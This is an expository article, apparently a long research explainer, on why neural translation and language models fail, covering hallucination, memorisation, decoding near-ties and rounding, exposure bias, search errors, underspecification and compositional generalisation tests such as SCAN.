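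Low-resource languages remain difficult to translate. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems in May and June on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. Google Translate and Microsoft Translator usually beat the language models on low-resource languages. Some systems scored below 5 BLEU when translating into languages such as Dinka, which is spoken in South Sudan. The researchers attribute the language models' lowest scores to hallucination, but a very poor translation can score as low without being hallucinated. Three of the five language models were small, cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so these scores may understate what the best models can do.

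### Speech recognition

Speech recognition systems are often sequence-to-sequence models too, with audio as the input. In *Careless Whisper*, published in 2024, Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper as it was in 2023. About 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence. They occurred more often when speakers paused for longer, which is common in people with aphasia, a language disorder. During a pause, the decoder has little to transcribe but can still produce fluent text. Output unrelated to the input therefore isn't limited to translation, but the study didn't measure memorisation, so it doesn't establish whether the cause is the same.

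### Does useful memorisation have to make a model fragile?

Raunak and colleagues expected their findings to apply to larger models. Collecting more text doesn't remove the long tail, because a bigger corpus adds new rare words and phrases as well as more examples of the old ones. If a model must memorise the tail, and memorised examples are fragile, then scale alone won't solve the problem.

The first step of that argument is sound, but Feldman's theory does not support the second. Memorising an example improves accuracy on new inputs only through coupling, where the model also gives the right answer for similar inputs. Adding one common word to the front of a sentence produces a very similar input. If the translation fails there, the memorised answer works for almost nothing except the original sentence, so memorising it does little for accuracy on new inputs. The most useful memorisation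 would be robust to such changes.

The removal experiment by Dankers and colleagues shows that helpful training examples can also be fragile, so real models may still be unable to have the benefit without the fragility. But Dankers and Raunak also found that a little extra training can reduce the failures. They trained each teacher for another 200 steps on examples that it already translated confidently and almost exactly as in the reference. Oscillatory hallucinations fell by 55% in the teachers and 59% in their students, while BLEU stayed within about 0.2% of its former value on average. Extra training on random examples did not reduce these hallucinations. Extractive memorisation fell by 13% in the teachers and 24% in the students, though this varied widely between language pairs.

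The fragility therefore seems to come from how these models learned, rather than being an unavoidable result of learning rare examples. The evidence is limited, because the 200-step repair targeted repetitive output and wasn't tested on the memorised sentences with a word added in front. Nobody appears to have run that test on a large language model, which would be much harder because it requires training many copies with and without the same examples.

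## How one wrong word spreads through the rest of the output

A decoder predicts each token from the source and the tokens it has already written, so one different word can change everything after it. In Fadaee and Monz's bus sentence, the outputs "a coach with 43 senior citizens as passengers" and "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger" diverge right after "a". Once the model has written "45-year-old", it has used the number as an age, so "with 45 senior citizens" no longer fits, and the coach becomes the only passenger.

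A very small change in the network's scores can cause the first switch. Suppose the two most likely next tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The network gives each token a score called a logit, and the gap between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Here the gap is ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, so raising the second logit by more than that relative to the first makes the second token more likely. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the gap would be 2.2, about 55 times as large.

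Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write down the general condition. If $z(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ and $\Delta z(v)$ is the amount by which some disturbance changes it, the top token $v_1$ loses its place exactly when some other token $v$ satisfies

$$\Delta z(v)-\Delta z(v_1)>z(v_1)-z(v)$$

Although this is only a rearrangement, it shows that even a tiny disturbance is enough to change which token is chosen if the leading tokens are nearly tied, and that a large one has no effect if it shifts their logits equally. Adding "sehr" to a sentence changes the encoder's vectors and so shifts the logits at least slightly. If "relieved" and "easier" were nearly tied, the switch between them need not reflect anything the model has learned about "sehr".

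Any procedure that picks one output from gradually changing probabilities must sometimes switch abruptly from one output to another. This becomes a problem when one of the nearly tied options is wrong or leads to errors later in the output.

### Rounding can change the output by itself

Greedy decoding has no deliberate randomness, but it reliably repeats its output only if the computer does the arithmetic in the same way each time. Language models usually run in 16-bit number formats such as BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If 1 comes second, each small number is lost in rounding and the sum is 1. If the two small numbers come first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers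 depends on the hardware and on how many prompts it handles at once.

Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with greedy decoding on twelve hardware set-ups. In BF16, one small reasoning model gave different outputs on different set-ups for more than 90% of the problems in a maths benchmark, compared with only 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format. In one case, the most likely next word was "know" in one run, at 49.75% to 43.91% for "have", and "have" in another, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". The log-odds between the two words shifted by about 0.125, though the prompt and weights were the same.

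Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different outputs in the two formats. They estimated that switching formats typically changed the gap between the smallest model's two leading logits by 0.037, which is almost exactly the size of the gap in the example above. That model's outputs diverged on 59 maths prompts, and in 30 of these the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the outputs first differed.

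The effect on quality varied by model and task. The model Qwen2.5-3B got 27 of 100 maths problems right in one format and 28 in the other, but 9 were right only in the first and 10 only in the second. The average barely changed even though 19 answers switched between right and wrong, as can happen with volatile translations. For Llama-3.2-3B, a more accurate model, only 2% of answers switched. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in the two formats only 26% of the time, but its programs gave the same test results 98% of the time.

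Neither study tested translation, where rounding should matter less. In most of Du and colleagues' models, outputs diverged at a median of 34 to 50 tokens, and many translated sentences are shorter than that. But the studies show that near-ties are common enough in real models for a meaningless disturbance to change many outputs.

### Exposure bias and the compounding estimate

In training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it predicts from the words it has already produced. This mismatch is called exposure bias. It is thought to cause error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones, but Wu, Tan and colleagues distinguish the two in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018).

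A simple calculation makes the danger look severe. If each token is right 99% of the time, all 25 tokens of a sentence are right with probability

$$0.99^{25}\approx 0.78$$

and all 250 tokens of a longer text with probability 0.08. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula for tasks with many steps and state its two assumptions. Accuracy is constant and independent of what happened earlier, and no mistake gets corrected, so a single one ruins the result.

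Both assumptions are doubtful in translation. In "I am easier and modest", the model chose a wrong word and then translated the rest acceptably, but in the bus sentence several errors came together. If errors cluster, the same average error rate leaves more sentences without errors. With 1% of tokens wrong, four 25-token sentences contain one wrong token on average. If wrong tokens always came in runs of five, only one sentence in twenty would contain any.

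Exposure bias also has little effect on the 0.78 estimate. By the chain rule, the probability of a flawless sentence is the product of the probabilities of getting each token right when all the earlier ones are right, which is essentially the situation the model trains in. After the first mistake, though, exposure bias can make the rest of the output worse.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that the error rate is constant. It cites measurements suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text gets longer. Long texts could therefore be much more likely to be free of errors than the formula predicts, but the chance for a single sentence hardly changes. If the average error rate stays at 1% and all the errors fall on a tenth of the tokens, a 25-token sentence still has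 a chance of about 0.77 of being flawless.

### Hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text

Wang and Sennrich looked for the damage in translations of text unlike the training data. They trained German–English Transformers on medical text and tested them on medical text and four other domains: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Native German speakers checked the translations for hallucinations, including partly fluent ones. Hallucinations made up 1% to 2% of translations in the medical test set and 33% to 35% in the other domains.

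One source sentence was "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" (so do not listen to the deniers). The model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." The first two words are a reasonable start, since the source is a negative command. But the model was trained on a great many medicine leaflets, where "drive or use machines" often follows "Do not".

To see why such a continuation survives, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that the model gave to each token in correct translations of the unfamiliar text and in random sentences of equal length from the medical test set. The correct translations had a clear advantage only in the first few tokens. After that, the model gave both about the same probability, so once the decoder has started an unrelated sentence, continuing it carries almost no penalty. Later tokens showed a similar pattern on medical text, but the correct translation had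 a much larger advantage at the start, so the decoder rarely began an unrelated sentence.

### Minimum risk training

If the problem is that the model never practises on its own outputs, the obvious remedy is to let it. In minimum risk training, the model generates several complete translations $\tilde y$ of each source sentence, and training lowers their expected error:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{\tilde y\in S(x)}\tilde P(\tilde y\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y)$$

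Here $S(x)$ is the set of sampled translations, $\tilde P$ is the model's probability for each one, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, and $\Delta$ is the error, which Wang and Sennrich defined as one minus a smoothed sentence BLEU score. Suppose a bad sample has error 0.9 and probability 0.7, and a good one has error 0.2 and probability 0.3. The risk is 0.69. Swapping the probabilities would reduce it to 0.41, so training moves probability towards the good sample. The ordinary likelihood loss uses neither sample, because neither is the reference translation. Reinforcement learning in current models also trains on whole sampled outputs.

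Wang and Sennrich first trained their models with the likelihood loss and then applied minimum risk training with four samples per sentence. They did this with and without label smoothing, a technique that keeps a model from assigning too much probability to the training answers. The table gives the share of hallucinations outside the medical domain for three beam sizes, where a beam of one is greedy decoding.

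| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Likelihood, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Likelihood with label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

At the usual beam size of four, minimum risk training reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29% and from 33% to 26%. BLEU rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points outside the medical domain but barely changed within it, so a test on familiar text alone would have shown little benefit.

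Wider beams produced more hallucinations with every kind of training. A narrow beam drops an unrelated sentence early if its first tokens look improbable. A beam of 50 may keep the sentence, which can then become the output if its later tokens are at least as probable as those of a correct translation. The columns for beams of 1 and 50 come from only 200 translations per system, so a gap of three or four points between two entries could easily be chance, but minimum risk training did better in all six comparisons.

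However, about four fifths of the hallucinations remained. Exposure bias may explain only a minority of them, or minimum risk training may only partly correct it. The improvement doesn't prove that exposure bias caused the others, because minimum risk training not only trains the model on its own outputs but also penalises outputs that share no words with the reference, which is roughly what a hallucination is.

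Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, applied a variant of the method to a different fault. English versions of medical abstracts often begin with the article's title in square brackets, while the paired German text leaves it out. A model trained on such pairs translated a bracketed title about work strain and sleep as "Zusammenfassung" (summary), but with minimum risk training it translated the title properly. Removing the brackets from the source also seemed to help, so the brackets were part of the problem. The gains in BLEU were small, typically a few tenths of a point on the English–German test.

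### Is error propagation overstated?

Wu and colleagues thought that researchers blamed too much on error propagation. The second half of a translated sentence usually scores lower than the first, and the standard explanation was that errors accumulate from left to right. They tested this by training models to generate the sentence from right to left. If accumulated errors were the main cause, the left half, which these models generate last, should score lower. The BLEU scores below are so low because each half is compared with the full reference.

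| Target language and order of writing | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| German, left to right | 7.90 | 6.60 |
| German, right to left | 7.11 | 6.45 |
| Japanese, left to right | 7.90 | 8.70 |
| Japanese, right to left | 7.45 | 9.24 |

The left half of the output was better in German and the right half was better in Japanese, whether the model wrote from left to right or right to left. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sentence structure, because the half with the clearer structure is easier to predict. English tends to put the main element before its modifiers, German does so less consistently, and Japanese puts the modifiers first.

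They also found that errors do propagate. When they fed the model the correct preceding words during testing, translations from English into Chinese improved by 1.70 BLEU in the first half and 2.64 in the second. These gains may exaggerate the effect of errors, because the correct preceding words also reveal the reference translator's style and choice of synonyms, and matching these raises the BLEU score.

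Outside translation, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found even less damage. They trained a language model on Wikipedia and had it continue either real text or text it had written itself. If errors accumulated, the continuations of its own text should have been clearly worse, and the gap should have widened with longer openings. On several automatic measures, the difference was under 1%, and it hardly changed as the opening grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Shuffling the words of a real opening did more damage, but the model still wrote recognisable English. BLEU was 6% to 10% higher after real text than after shuffled text.

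These results conflict with Wang and Sennrich's less than they appear to. A model writing open-ended text can recover from a strange beginning by continuing with something sensible. A translation has to preserve the meaning of the source, so a decoder that recovers by writing fluent text about something else has produced a hallucination. Wu and colleagues measured averages on ordinary test sets, where hallucinations are rare. Error propagation can therefore account for little of the average loss in quality but a large share of the worst failures.

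### Source words and words already written

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, tried to measure directly how much a prediction draws on the source and how much on the output so far. They took the logit of the predicted token and traced it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that had contributed to it. The method, layerwise relevance propagation, keeps the total constant, so at every step $t$

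$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{target})=1$$

where "target" means the words already written. The first output token depends entirely on the source. In an English–French Transformer, the source's share then fell as the sentence went on, with a sharp drop at the end marker. This is not a fault in itself, since later words have to fit grammatically with more text.

The important test was to give the decoder the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. Even when this beginning was only one token long, the source's share fell sharply and stayed lower for all the positions that followed. Minimum risk training made the model draw more on the source after such a beginning, as Wang and Sennrich's explanation predicts. So did a method that takes less computation, replacing 10% of the preceding words with random ones during training. Models trained on more data also relied more on the source in general.

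Contrary to the usual account, the model drew on the source more when it continued its own translations than when it continued human ones. Voita and colleagues suggest that its own translations are simpler and therefore easier to continue. The risk thus comes from the occasional beginning that is unrelated to the source, not from the model's own words in general.

The method can count only the inputs that raised the logit, or also those that lowered it. Voita and colleagues counted only those that raised it, because including the others produced patterns that didn't look reasonable to them. That choice was a judgement, so the exact shares are less trustworthy than the comparisons between models.

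### Search errors and model errors

A wrong translation can come from the model's probabilities or from the decoder, the procedure that turns them into a sentence. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) calls it a model error when the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one, and a search error when the decoder misses the output with the highest probability.

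Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to separate search errors from model errors. Greedy decoding missed the most probable output for 73.6% of sentences, a beam of ten for 57.7%, and a beam of 100 for 53.6%. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable output was almost always the empty string. A larger Transformer did better, but the empty string was still the most probable output for 25.8% of all sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the models' probabilities were a very poor measure of whether a translation covers its source. Dividing the log-probability by the output's length, a common remedy, corrected the length of the outputs, but exact search still scored slightly worse than ordinary beam search.

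Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, disagreed about what was at fault. The most probable output can be very improbable. If each token in a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty output with a probability of 0.001 is more probable. But sampling from that model would produce the empty output only about once in a thousand draws.

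Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 random translations of each source sentence from Transformers trained to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. Most sentences yielded no empty translations, and the rest yielded 1.2 on average. On standard German–English news tests, in either direction, the beam search output appeared among the 1,000 random translations for fewer than half of the sentences. The random translations also resembled human ones more closely in length and word choice than the beam search outputs did. Eikema and Aziz therefore put at least part of the blame on searching for the single most probable output, rather than on likelihood training.

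They proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding instead, which picks the candidate most similar on average to the other samples:

$$y^*=\arg\max_{h}\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}u\!\left(y^{(s)},h\right)$$

Here $y^{(1)}$ to $y^{(S)}$ are random translations from the model, $h$ is one of them, and $u$ measures similarity. An empty string resembles none of the others, so the method doesn't choose it. On METEOR, a score based on matching words, the method with 30 samples averaged 26.0 for Nepali and Sinhala, against 24.3 for beam search, but scored 34.4 on German news, against 37.1. The probabilities contained useful information that beam search didn't use, but the method needed more than 30 samples or a better measure of similarity to use it well.

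Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that the most probable output of even a perfectly trained model can be terrible. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs instead. A good translation is still the most probable output as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But if a scientific abstract could be written in 2¹⁰⁰ good ways, each is so improbable that one bad example in a trillion is far more than enough to make a bad output the most probable. So an empty output being the most probable doesn't prove that training failed. When Yoshida and colleagues required a translation model's outputs to have a given length, the most probable ones were nearly always fluent and relevant, as long as that length was sufficient.

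They also found that the most probable response from a language model can be empty. This was true for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts given to LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions further trained on instructions. The prompts for which LLaMA-7B's most probable response was not empty were mostly factual questions with a single right answer.

"I am easier and modest" is still wrong. The model may have given the right sentence a higher probability overall but lost it during the search, or it may have given the wrong sentence a higher probability. We could tell which happened only by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences.

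### Earlier mistakes in language models

Later experiments on language models support the idea that mistakes make further mistakes more likely, at least in long tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words appeared one at a time. They scored each update separately, so an earlier mistake in the total didn't make a correct addition count as wrong. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

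To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of errors. Larger models were no less susceptible to these errors. The researchers suggest that training models to predict likely text causes this susceptibility, because after a history full of errors, another error is the likely continuation.

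Other studies also suggest that one error makes later errors more likely. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed almost perfect up to a certain length, then collapsed faster than it would have if errors were independent. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that whether new text was correct depended mainly on whether the text before it was correct, while length had a smaller, separate effect.

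*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier mistakes can mislead models even on problems they would otherwise answer confidently. As evidence, it cites a weak correlation between a model's accuracy on each problem with and without mistakes in the conversation. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was 0.30 after two earlier mistakes and about zero after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.73 after two, so the problems that were easier for that model without the mistakes mostly remained easier with them.

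Models that reason before answering did much better in the running-total experiment. Errors in the history did not make them more likely to go wrong, and they could complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, completed more than 2,100.

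## What likelihood training on a finite corpus leaves undetermined

According to one general argument, a model that learns by maximum likelihood has to fail somewhere, whatever its architecture. The argument has four steps:

1. A finite corpus omits most of the contexts in which a phrase can occur.
2. Likelihood training only makes a model fit well on average.
3. The data therefore don't determine what the model does in the contexts they omit.
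4. Some of what it does there will be wrong.

The first three steps are largely true, but the last doesn't follow from them. Even when both a right and a wrong answer fit the data, something in the model's design or training may favour the right one. Whatever settles the choice is called inductive bias.

### How much a corpus leaves out

A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 30,000⁵, or about 2.4 × 10²², five-word strings. The 4.5 million sentence pairs used to train the original English–German Transformer contain roughly 100 million such strings. Even a corpus of 20 trillion words would contain fewer than one in a billion of the possible strings.

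This comparison exaggerates the problem, because almost all of those strings are gibberish. If only about 50 words could sensibly follow any given word, there would be about 190 billion sensible five-word strings, and a corpus of 20 trillion words could contain each of them a hundred times. A real corpus would still miss many, because common phrases take up most of it. Under the same assumption, there would be about 6 × 10³⁶ sensible twenty-word sentences, so almost every long sentence is new.

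Image datasets have similar gaps. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) looked at which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Most noun-adjective pairs never appeared, and plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or missing.

Gaps in the data do not always cause errors, however. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small artificial language of 20,910 commands. A network has to turn each command, such as "jump left", into a sequence of actions (LTURN JUMP). A recurrent network trained on a random 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. With 2% it got 54% right, and with 1% only 5%.

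The 2% sample omitted nearly all the full commands but few of their parts. Most commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after", and every shorter command used in the test also occurred in the sample, eight times on average. Missing combinations did far less harm when the training data contained their parts.

Translation models can go wrong even on phrases that appear in their training data. Fadaee and Monz inserted words into sentences that formed five-word phrases already found in the data, yet the translation sometimes got worse.

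### What a good average allows

The likelihood loss adds up the model's performance over the corpus, so a good total can hide bad results on a few inputs. To measure how bad, let $P^*(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a human translator renders $x$ as $y$, and $P(y\mid x)$ the model's probability for the same output. The standard measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

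$$D(x)=\sum_y P^*(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P^*(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x)}$$

$D(x)$ is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The expected loss on new text equals the average of $D(x)$ plus a constant that depends only on how much human translations vary, so lowering the loss means lowering the average divergence.

Suppose that this average is at most $\varepsilon$, and take any set $A$ of inputs with total probability $m$. Since no divergence is negative, leaving out the inputs outside $A$ can't increase the sum:

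$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\sum_{x}p(x)D(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{x\in A}p(x)D(x)=m\,\bar D_A
\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar D_A\le\frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$, and $\bar D_A$ is the average divergence within $A$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $m=0.001$, the limit is 10 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

An average loss of 0.01 nats per sentence is excellent. If every sentence had just one correct translation, a model could reach this average by giving that translation a probability of 0.99 each time. It could also reach it by giving the correct translation a probability of 1 on 999 inputs in every thousand and $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, on the other one.

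The correct translation can have a much higher probability than that and still lose. If its probability is just under 0.5, a single wrong translation can beat it, and the divergence is only 0.69 nats. An average divergence of 0.01 nats therefore allows errors on up to about 1.4% of inputs. The near-copies of any one sentence make up a far smaller share of ordinary text, so errors on them barely affect the average. With enough users, though, even very rare failures become almost certain, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

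All this concerns what a good average permits, and the models that training actually produces may do better. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied how often a model gives a human output at most $1/N$ of the probability it should have. They call this share the coverage profile and show that

$$\text{Cov}_N\le\frac{\text{average divergence}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

For an average divergence of 0.01 and $N=20{,}000$, the limit is 0.11%, close to the one in a thousand above. No tighter limit holds for every pair of distributions.

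Maximum likelihood still limits which model training can select. If a model underrates a training example by a factor of $N$, its log-likelihood on that example is $\ln N$ lower than that of the true distribution. If the true distribution is among the models that training can choose from, the selected model must have at least as high a likelihood on the corpus as the true distribution, so it can't underrate many training examples by a large factor. Chen and colleagues proved that, given enough data, this also holds for new examples.

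A model can be accurate in almost all cases even when its average divergence is infinite. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the corpus has 5,000 examples. The outcome has a 61% chance of never occurring in the corpus. If it never occurs, the maximum-likelihood model gives it a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite even though the model is badly wrong about only one case in 10,000.

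The theorem is more reassuring about disasters than about volatility, because it covers only underrating by a factor of eight or more. A word that should have a probability near 1 can lose to a competitor if the model gives the correct word 0.45, which underrates it by a factor of only 2.2.

### Same training data, different behaviour

If the data don't determine what a model does in new contexts, models trained on the same data may behave differently there. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) tested this in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, using a task simple enough for the right rule to be obvious. The input is a string of symbols from an alphabet of 40. The network must replace each symbol with a group of three symbols from that symbol's own output alphabet. The replacement for one symbol shouldn't depend on the other symbols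 in the input.

Weber and colleagues trained 50 small recurrent networks on the same 100,000 examples, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Each training input had 5 to 10 symbols, all different. They then tested each network on inputs like those in training and on three unfamiliar kinds.

| Test inputs | Worst network | Average | Best network |
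|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 symbols, no repeats | 99.73% | 99.85% | 99.88% |
| With repeated symbols | 45.70% | 86.67% | 99.85% |
| 1 to 4 symbols | 32.80% | 64.36% | 96.35% |
| 11 to 15 symbols | 0.15% | 32.09% | 97.60% |

Two of the 50 networks each scored 99.86% on ordinary inputs but differed widely on unfamiliar ones. The first got 97.60% of the longer inputs right and 45.70% of those with repeated symbols, while the second got 0.15% and 98.55%. Across all 50 networks, those that did well on repeated symbols tended to do badly on longer inputs (correlation −0.71). No network averaged more than 79.52% over the three tests on unfamiliar inputs.

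The networks could have learned a rule such as "always stop by the thirtieth output symbol", because nothing in the training data contradicts it. Training inputs have at most ten symbols, and each becomes three output symbols. The scoring was strict, since one wrong symbol made the whole output count as wrong, and the networks were tiny. But Weber and colleagues made the test easier than usual by choosing two training settings based on performance on a mixture that included repeated symbols and unfamiliar lengths.

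D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. In one of their examples, case counts from early in an epidemic determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate (one divided by the length of the illness). Growth is 0.2 per day both for a transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day illness and for a rate of 0.7 with a two-day illness. In the standard model of epidemics, about 30% of people are ill at the peak in the first case, but under 5% in the second.

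The researchers then retrained much larger networks with different seeds. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. On brightened versions, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the training data determined behaviour in some unfamiliar conditions much better than in others.

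Language models varied too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings from all 100 models correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how strongly each model linked occupations with women, for example by comparing how similar it rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The correlation between the strength of these links and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seeds.

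Underspecification does not explain every failure. Some image classifiers for skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Those marks predict the diagnosis so well in the training data that any model that fits the data as well as possible must use them. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and expect retrained copies of a model to share it, whereas underspecification makes the copies differ.

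By that standard, the errors with ambiguous words in Emelin and colleagues' study seem partly structural and partly dependent on the random seed. Corpus statistics predicted which sentences were at risk, which suggests a structural cause, but most of the edits that misled one Transformer didn't mislead a copy trained with a different seed.

### Why errors don't follow from missing data

A model can be right on inputs missing from its training data, but fitting those data does not guarantee it. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, considers a network that should output 1 if an odd number of the three binary digits in its input are 1, and 0 otherwise. The training data contain six of the eight possible inputs and omit 100 and 110. All four ways of filling in the two missing outputs fit the training data perfectly, but only one follows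 the rule.

A network that picked one of the four at random would be fully correct a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that the network first turns the first two digits into an intermediate value with only two settings, then combines this value with the third digit. In the training data, 101 and 011 give 0, while 001 and 111 give 1. The network can fit these only by using one setting for the pairs 10 and 01 and the other for 00 and 11. It must therefore give 100 the same answer as 010, and 110 the same answer as 000. Since 010 and 000 are both in the training data, the network gets both new inputs right.

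With four possible settings, the network could give the pair 10 its own setting and produce any output for 100. Training does not favor any of these solutions over the others, so something else must restrict the network to two settings.

Li gave a computer-checked proof of a general version. Correct answers on the training data guarantee correct answers on new combinations if the network's steps match those of the task and its intermediate values keep all the distinctions the task needs and no others. Li also proved that these conditions are necessary for the guarantee, but only by assuming that every input to each step had already appeared in training. The result is hard to apply to translation, because nobody knows the right sequence of steps for turning German into English.

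### The networks that couldn't "jump twice"

Ordinary networks often lack the right inductive bias. Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent designs on SCAN, and performance fell sharply when they held out particular kinds of commands from training instead of a random sample. The table gives the best result for each test.

| What the test commands required | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random commands from the same range as the training set | 99.8% |
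| New combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the training data contained "jump" only by itself, alongside commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A person would know at once what "jump twice" means. "Turn left" also appeared only by itself, but its action, LTURN, occurs in the output of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had many examples of LTURN in longer sequences and none of JUMP.

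In nearly every case the network gave its wrong output a higher probability than the right one, so the decoder did not cause the errors. The result for "turn left" was good but still included some strange errors. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small English–French translator. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" to the training data, translated as "je suis daxiste", and tested the invented adjective in eight other short sentences, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". The model translated one of the eight correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "tired" replaced "daxy", but the training data contained "tired" in 80 different constructions.

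The "jump" test is demanding because nothing in the data shows that "jump" can be used like "walk". The researchers thought people would infer this but a network might not, so they added a few examples of "jump" in longer commands. With 8 such examples, accuracy on the remaining combinations reached 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The network could learn the pattern, but it needed many more examples than a person would.

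Chance sometimes supplies the bias. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to the SCAN paper, cites an experiment by Liska and colleagues in which recurrent networks rarely learned to combine functions properly through ordinary training. The few that succeeded differed from the rest only in their random starting point.

### Changing the bias

Researchers have since found more dependable ways to make networks pass the "jump" test, such as changing the architecture. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that handles the meaning of words separately from their order and did much better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. The paper attributes the usual failure to real regularities in the training set, such as "jump" never occurring with another word.

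Another approach keeps the architecture the same and changes the training examples. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard Transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with some worked examples and a new command to carry out. The meanings of words changed from task to task, so memorising them didn't help. The network had to infer each meaning from the examples and combine it with the others.

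On new combinations with "jump", the Transformer's error rate fell from 99.27% with ordinary training to 0.22%. In COGS, another artificial benchmark, a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Its error rate for familiar words in new roles fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. Training still used the ordinary likelihood loss, so likelihood training in itself doesn't prevent a network from learning such rules.

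The method left the error rate at 100% for SCAN commands that needed longer outputs and for three new kinds of sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that a network trained this way can handle a new task only if the task resembles its training tasks. In a similar task with an invented language, people gave the expected answer only 80.7% of the time.

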